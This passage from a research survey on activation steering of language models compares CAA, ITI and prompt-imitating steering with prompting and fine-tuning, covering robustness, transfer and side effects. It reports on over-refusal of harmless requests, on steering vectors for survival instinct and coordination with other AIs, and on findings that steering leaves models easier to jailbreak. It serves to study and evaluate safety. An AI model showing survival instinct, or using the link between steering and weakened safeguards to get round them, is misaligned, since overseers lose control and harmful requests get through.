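Replacing letters with numbers made little difference, which fits the idea that balanced CAA vectors do not rely on particular letters. The position prompt lowered the score in three models, and Base64 brought every score close to 0.5.

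These figures do not show how much of the steering effect survived, because the comparison lacks unsteered scores under the changed prompts. The role prompt might have raised refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat without any steering. The Base64 scores may simply mean that the models could not read the question and guessed. A better measure would compare the gains:

(steered − unsteered, changed prompt) / (steered − unsteered, ordinary prompt)

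Ding and colleagues instead divide the steered score under the changed prompt by the steered score under the ordinary one, and count a method as robust if this ratio never falls below 0.80. With two options, chance is 0.50, so a score that drops from 0.60 to chance has a ratio of 0.83, which still passes. For refusal, the only combination of method and model that passed was CAA on Gemma-7B, but its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with Base64, so the model went from slightly favouring refusal to slightly favouring the alternative.

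The benchmark has two other problems. The method it calls ITI adds a probe's direction to the residual stream, while Li and colleagues' method adds a mean difference to selected attention heads, so the benchmark's ITI results do not apply to their method. The Llama 2 7B Chat scores for hallucination and corrigibility on ordinary prompts are identical for every method, which suggests a copying error. The refusal scores do not have this problem.

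### How specific the effect is

Before testing whether an effect carries over to new subjects, it helps to know how much of it depends on the vector's direction. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined this for a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. It compared the vector with 960 others, each scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount (a KL divergence of about 0.1).

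Random directions produced 26% of the CAA vector's effect on average, so adding almost any vector of this size made the model look somewhat less sycophantic on the test. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions is therefore good evidence that direction matters, but weak evidence that a vector points in exactly the right direction.

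A stricter comparison used the same contrast pairs but reversed each one with probability one half before averaging. This should remove the link with sycophancy while keeping other features of the data. Four of the 320 resulting vectors had a larger effect than the original CAA vector, so CAA missed the significance threshold set in advance.

But many of these comparison vectors still resembled the original, or its reverse. Let u be the original vector scaled to length one, and dᵢ the difference within the i-th pair. The standard deviation of the cosine similarities between the comparison vectors and the original is roughly

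A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

More pairs do not necessarily make A smaller. Here A was 0.61, and a quarter of the comparison vectors had a cosine similarity to the original vector above 0.5. The four that beat the original had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so their success is only weak evidence against it, because they were nearly copies of it.

CAA also failed a requirement on the questions it affected worst, where at least seven of 128 moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The test can be passed, since a vector that makes a model continue English text in French met every requirement in both models tested.

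### New subject matter

Luo and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They used separate statements to compute the vectors and to test them, so the experiment seems to test whether the method works on new material, not whether a vector from the earlier experiment does. Steering increased the average preference for the truthful answer in Qwen3-14B but reduced it in Gemma-3-27B. It did not reliably improve accuracy in either model or in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

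They then used the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors on 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. For each fact, the user gave a wrong answer in one prompt and the right answer in another. A truthfulness vector should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. The researchers scored each model by its preference among complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations.

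Steering raised the score in all four tests when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. A test with only mistaken users would have counted all four results as successes, although three look more like a tendency to contradict people. The exception was Qwen's preference among complete answers, where steering helped whether the user was right or wrong.

The models ranked in the opposite order on written answers. Three people rated replies generated with and without steering. When the user was wrong, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, and there was no sign of harm when the user was right. For Qwen, the gain was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The test covered only 64 facts, and a length limit cut off nearly all the replies.

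*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found more generally that this kind of steering is reliable only on inputs similar to those used to compute the vector. ITI's small gains outside TruthfulQA are more encouraging, as is the variety of settings in which Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked. A vector computed from many kinds of honest and dishonest replies may be more likely to work on a new subject than one computed from a single type of question.

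### Moving to another model

A steering vector is specific to one model's activation space. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers per activation and Llama 2 13B has 5,120, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other. Two unrelated models with activations of the same size would still use their dimensions differently. Reusing a vector directly is therefore realistic mainly when one model is a further-trained version of the other.

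In that case it can work well. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model and added them to the chat version, which was further trained on human feedback. Much of the effect carried over, especially between layers 10 and 15. The vectors from the two models generally became less alike in later layers, apart from a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. The researchers infer that the extra training changed these layers less. Similarly, persona vectors from early in OLMo's pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

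Researchers have to compute a new vector for an unrelated model, so the test is whether the method also works there. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in another, and this held when they added two more models, with 2 and 70 billion parameters. This helps researchers choose which behaviours to steer, but it does not guarantee an effect of any particular size.

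ITI's results varied more. When Gao and colleagues tuned their version of ITI on NormBank, the best settings raised the target score by 16.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9.5 in Mistral 7B and 1.0 in Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it by 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels were still readable in all four models, and even in Llama the best attention head separated them with 78.5% accuracy.

Model size may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Activation Steering with Llama 2 Models and Refusal Mechanisms* (2025) tested CAA on refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B models and found that it became less effective as models grew. The test covered only one behaviour in one model family, and the same multiplier can amount to a weaker intervention in a larger model.

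*Steering off Course* (2025), the widest comparison of models, covered up to 36 models from 14 families. Many did not improve with steering, and some got worse. The paper tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task learned from examples in the prompt. It shows that a method that works in a few models may fail in others, but it did not test ITI or CAA, so its failure rates cannot be applied to them.

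The table summarizes the main results. Its percentages measure different things, so they show how well each effect carried over but can't be used to rank the changes by difficulty.

| What changed | Method | How much of the effect survived |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options to written answers | CAA, Llama 2 7B Chat | Five of seven vectors worked in both directions; refusal did not change |
| Letters swapped, balanced training data | CAA, hallucination and refusal | 94% to 110% |
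| Letters reassigned, unbalanced training data | CAA, four models | About 22% of the effect followed the meaning |
| Letters reassigned, unbalanced training data | Version of ITI, three models | About 8% followed the meaning |
| System prompt asking for the opposite | CAA, Llama 2 13B Chat | About 85% on average |
| Instructions for or against the behaviour | CAA, about 40 datasets | Similar order of behaviours, with lower steerability on average |
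| Question encoded in Base64 | CAA and a probe direction | Scores near chance, but no unsteered comparison |
| New science facts, user right or wrong | CAA, two models | Worked for both kinds of user in one of four automatic tests, and in written answers from one of two models |
| Base model to its chat version | CAA, Llama 2 7B | Much of it, especially in layers 10 to 15 |
| 7B to 70B, with new vectors | CAA, refusal in Llama 2 | Weaker in larger models |

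## Steering against prompting and fine-tuning, with its side effects

People can change a model's behaviour by adding instructions or examples to the prompt, or by fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights on examples of what they want. A steering vector takes more work to set up than a prompt, so it is worth using only if it does something a prompt can't, or does the same thing with less damage. Testing this requires comparing a steered model with a prompted one, not just with an unsteered one.

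### ITI with the same data as its rivals

Li and colleagues compared ITI with few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, giving each method the same 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, about 40. Few-shot prompting puts example questions and answers before the real question, and no more examples would fit in the model's context window. For fine-tuning, they trained all the weights to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. The informative share is again the combined score divided by the truth rate.

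| Method | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |

ITI and the prompt produced true answers about equally often, but practically all the answers with the prompt were also informative. The prompt raised multiple-choice accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 0.2 for ITI. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score by another 1.9 points but did not improve multiple-choice accuracy. This gain is small given that choosing ITI's settings took about 40 more questions.

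The fine-tuning score is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because 40 questions is a tiny training set for a model with 7 billion weights. Unlike a chat model, LLaMA-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, so worked examples were probably the best way to prompt it.

### CAA on top of a system prompt

Panickssery and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B Chat. They wrote system prompts that asked for each of their seven behaviours and then added the CAA vector. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

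| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

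Combining a prompt with the steering vector gave the highest score for five of the seven behaviours. The prompt asking for hallucination had almost no effect by itself, but adding the vector raised the score from 0.52 to 0.87. For sycophancy, adding the vector to the prompt lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.63, and the refusal score also fell slightly.

The hallucination vector looks less impressive for reducing hallucination, which is what most people would want. A prompt against hallucination lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.47. Subtracting the vector instead lowered it to 0.42, and doing both also gave 0.42.

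Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have achieved more. They tried several system prompts and few-shot set-ups but could not search all the possibilities. They see this as an advantage of CAA, which needs no manual work on prompts. But CAA needs its own search for a layer and a multiplier, so a fair comparison would put the same effort into prompting and CAA.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice answers and had GPT-4 rate what the model then wrote. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the vector on some behaviours. For example, it raised the survival instinct rating from 4.75 to 8.86, while the vector raised it to 5.66. But it backfired in two cases that matter for truthfulness. Fine-tuning against hallucination raised the hallucination rating from 3.28 to 3.96, and fine-tuning towards sycophancy lowered the sycophancy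 rating from 0.58 to zero, whereas the vectors moved both ratings in the intended direction. Learning to pick the right letter evidently doesn't always change what a model writes. Better fine-tuning might have avoided these failures, since the researchers made only one pass through the training data and did not optimise the settings.

### AxBench

A much larger comparison went clearly against simple steering vectors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

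3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that discusses the bridge but ignores the question gets zero.

The table includes four methods not yet described. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 don't change the weights and instead learn an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1's edit uses a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. The last column shows how well a method detects the concept in a text.

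| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The mean difference detected concepts best but steered poorly, and probe weights detected them almost as well but steered even worse. ITI's comparison of directions had shown a similar gap between detection and steering on one benchmark, and here it holds on average over 500 concepts. The result is stronger evidence against simple vectors than against editing activations in general, because LoReFT, which came second, also edits activations.

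The test suited prompting because every concept began as a written description, which another language model turned into a prompt, and both Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions. The choice of examples may also have lowered the mean difference's score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions, so the difference also includes the two models' writing habits and some unrelated subject matter. Xenos and colleagues got 0.565 from a plain difference vector on balanced data for ten AxBench concepts, more than twice the average here but still well below their scores for prompting.

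Sparse autoencoders also did better in a later test. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that AxBench's automatically written feature labels were part of the problem. They matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the best matches and tuned the strength for each feature. On several of the sites, this steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Because they kept only well-matched features, the result shows what the best features can do rather than how a typical one performs. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

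### Training steering to imitate a prompt

If prompts work better than vectors, one option is to find out what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, do this in three steps:

1. Instruct the model to show a trait, and keep the answers that a judge rates as coherent and as showing the trait.
2. Run the model over each answer twice, once with the instruction and once without. The difference between the two activations at a token is what the instruction contributes there.
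3. Train a small function to reproduce these differences when the instruction is absent.

The differences turned out to be large at some tokens and close to zero at others. CAA and ITI make the same push at every token they steer, so they can't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the activation x determine the size of the push:

x′ = x + α·max(0, w·x + b)·z

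z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned values that determine how strongly the method steers each token. For example, the method adds 3αz if w·x + b is 3 and nothing if it is −1.

The table compares versions of this idea on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It gives the average trait score out of 100, with each method's strength set so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text.

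| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed push, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering from token to token helped by 9 to 25 points when the researchers steered one layer, but made little difference when they steered every layer, apparently because later layers can redistribute fixed steering to the right tokens. Most of the improvement over the mean difference therefore comes from training the vectors to imitate the prompt and from steering every layer. The trained vectors can outperform the prompt because they are trained only on answers in which the prompt worked.

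PSR at every layer also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 in the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 in the 9B model. It gained by expressing the concept more strongly, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. A stronger language model wrote the training answers for this test, so PSR learned from better examples than Gemma's own prompted answers.

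The results were more mixed for formatting instructions from IFEval, a test whose answers a program can check. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting, compared with 71.9% with the best steering method. Mistral 7B scored 69.2% with a trained, fixed vector added at every layer and 61.8% with prompting. Some instructions specify a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a vector for "use several sections" cannot convey.

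Combining the two worked best. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt, with both trained and tested on the same kinds of instruction, gave these results:

| Model | Prompt: instructions followed (%) | Prompt and PSR (%) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 83.2 | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 85.5 | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 93.1 | −0.2 |

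*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a still larger comparison, which evaluated 23 methods on the same two Gemma models using pairs of examples that answer the same instruction. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. For instance, PSR at every layer raised the concept score in the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, but it also caused an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

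This is compatible with Heyman and Vandeputte's results. The AxBench score measures only whether an answer is fluent, relevant and about the concept, while Yang and colleagues also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. They found that effects and side effects generally both grew with steering strength. Trained vectors tended to offer a better trade-off than vectors computed only from averages. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often remained, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

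### What steering costs in general ability

One measure of the damage from steering is language-modelling loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and it rose from 8.7 to 11.9. The loss rose more in the fine-tuned models that gained most from ITI. Alpaca's went from 2.56 to 2.92, and Vicuna's went from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubled its perplexity.

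Fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's loss to 2.10, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Li and colleagues, to stop fine-tuning from damaging the model, also trained it on the same collection of web text that they used to measure the loss. Steering also has the advantage that one can switch it off for requests that don't need it.

Panickssery and colleagues describe CAA's effect on capabilities as minimal. That is fair for adding most of their vectors, which changed the average probability of the right answer on MMLU by 0.02 or less. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.57. Because they had cut each question down to two options, guessing would give 0.50, so this drop removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. The model may only have become less certain, without choosing more wrong answers. Reporting accuracy as well would have helped to show whether this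 was the case.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to longer answers. The power-seeking vector, for example, badly damaged Llama's answers to school maths problems until Luo and colleagues protected the model's attention. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering the whole sequence can harm the writing at any strength, because it intervenes too often. They instead train vectors that act on only a few tokens of the prompt.

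### Side effects on closely related behaviour

A model can keep its general abilities and still lose something close to the behaviour that the vector targets. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call a method specific if it changes only what it is meant to change, and they separate three requirements:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
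- Control specificity means that it keeps related behaviour that should stay the same.
- Robustness specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under unfamiliar or misleading prompts.

They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they tried to make models rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. Asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship, a model should answer "Duke" if a supplied passage says the Duke Blue Devils won, although Arkansas did. It should still answer "Arkansas" if it gets no passage or an irrelevant one about the 1996 championship.

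The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the intended one, before and after steering with a mean difference.

| Model | Updated passage (%) | No passage (%) | Irrelevant passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The vector made all four models follow the passage more often, with little effect on their answers when there was no passage (first two columns). But it also made them follow passages they should have ignored, and three of the models almost stopped giving the right answer (third column). The other four methods had the same problem.

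The training examples probably explain much of this failure. Some had a passage that answered the question and others had no passage, but none had an irrelevant one. A direction for "use the text" fits these examples as well as a direction for "use the text if it is relevant". Adding irrelevant passages to the examples might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known problem cases may not protect against new ones.

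Their other experiment tested steering on harmless requests that safety-trained models sometimes refuse because the requests sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering made the models answer more of these requests. Their general abilities mostly stayed intact, and they still refused most openly harmful requests. But every model became easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, even when the researchers added examples of proper refusals to keep the model safe. In the activations, harmful requests disguised in this way lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised ones.

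Goyal and Daumé compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so their experiments don't show whether a prompt with the same aim would have the same side effects. A prompt telling the model to trust the passage could also make it trust an irrelevant one.

Steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when the target behaviour has no obvious connection to refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for a range of behaviours made models more vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5%, so capability tests alone would have missed the problem. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that this side effect can be separated from the intended effect and reduced.

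### Choosing between prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, suggest choosing by how far a change should reach and how long it should last. They recommend fine-tuning for lasting changes that should apply broadly, prompts for quick and task-specific ones, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context. Their recommendations rest on a reading of earlier work, not on new experiments. Together with the results above, they suggest the following order:

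1. **Start with a prompt.** Try several wordings, with and without worked examples, and pick the best on a set of development questions. If the result is good enough, stop there. Without access to the model's activations, the only other option is any fine-tuning that the provider offers.
2. **If the prompt falls short, find out what is missing.** If the model lacks a fact, or needs a detail that changes with each request, put it in the prompt. A fixed vector can't supply it.
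3. **Steer if the model is capable of the behaviour but doesn't show it reliably.** Steering also makes sense when the behaviour needs a finely adjustable strength, or when someone else controls the prompt. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, overcame much of the effect of a prompt that told Llama to deflect questions. An honest prompt without steering worked even better, so anyone able to change the prompt would have done better to change it.
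4. **Test the prompt and the vector together, even if the vector loses on its own.** Begin with a low strength, because the prompt already does part of the work, and check that the text stays coherent. For several behaviours at once, put most of them in the prompt, since Subbiah and colleagues found that vectors weaken one another.
5. **Fine-tune if the change should be permanent and apply to every request, or if the model lacks the skill.** This needs enough good examples, preferably full answers instead of letters. If the aim is only to avoid repeating a long instruction, training a vector to imitate the prompt is a lighter alternative.

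Fine-tuning and prompting can have side effects too, so whichever method wins should go through the same tests as the others.

### What a claim about steering should report

The failures above suggest a minimum set of results for anyone who claims that a steering vector works:

| Result to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores for a tuned prompt, the vector, and both together, with equal effort spent on tuning each | The vector adds nothing to a good prompt |
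| The same test with random vectors of equal length | Any push of that size has a similar effect |
| The share of inputs that move the wrong way, as well as the average | A good average hides many failures |
| Steered and unsteered scores under reworded prompts, opposing instructions and irrelevant context | The effect, or the behaviour around it, depends on familiar prompts |
| Accuracy on knowledge and on longer reasoning, with the score for guessing, and the loss on ordinary text | The model has become less capable |
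| Refusal rates for harmless, openly harmful and disguised harmful requests, before and after steering | The vector has made the model overcautious or weakened its safeguards |
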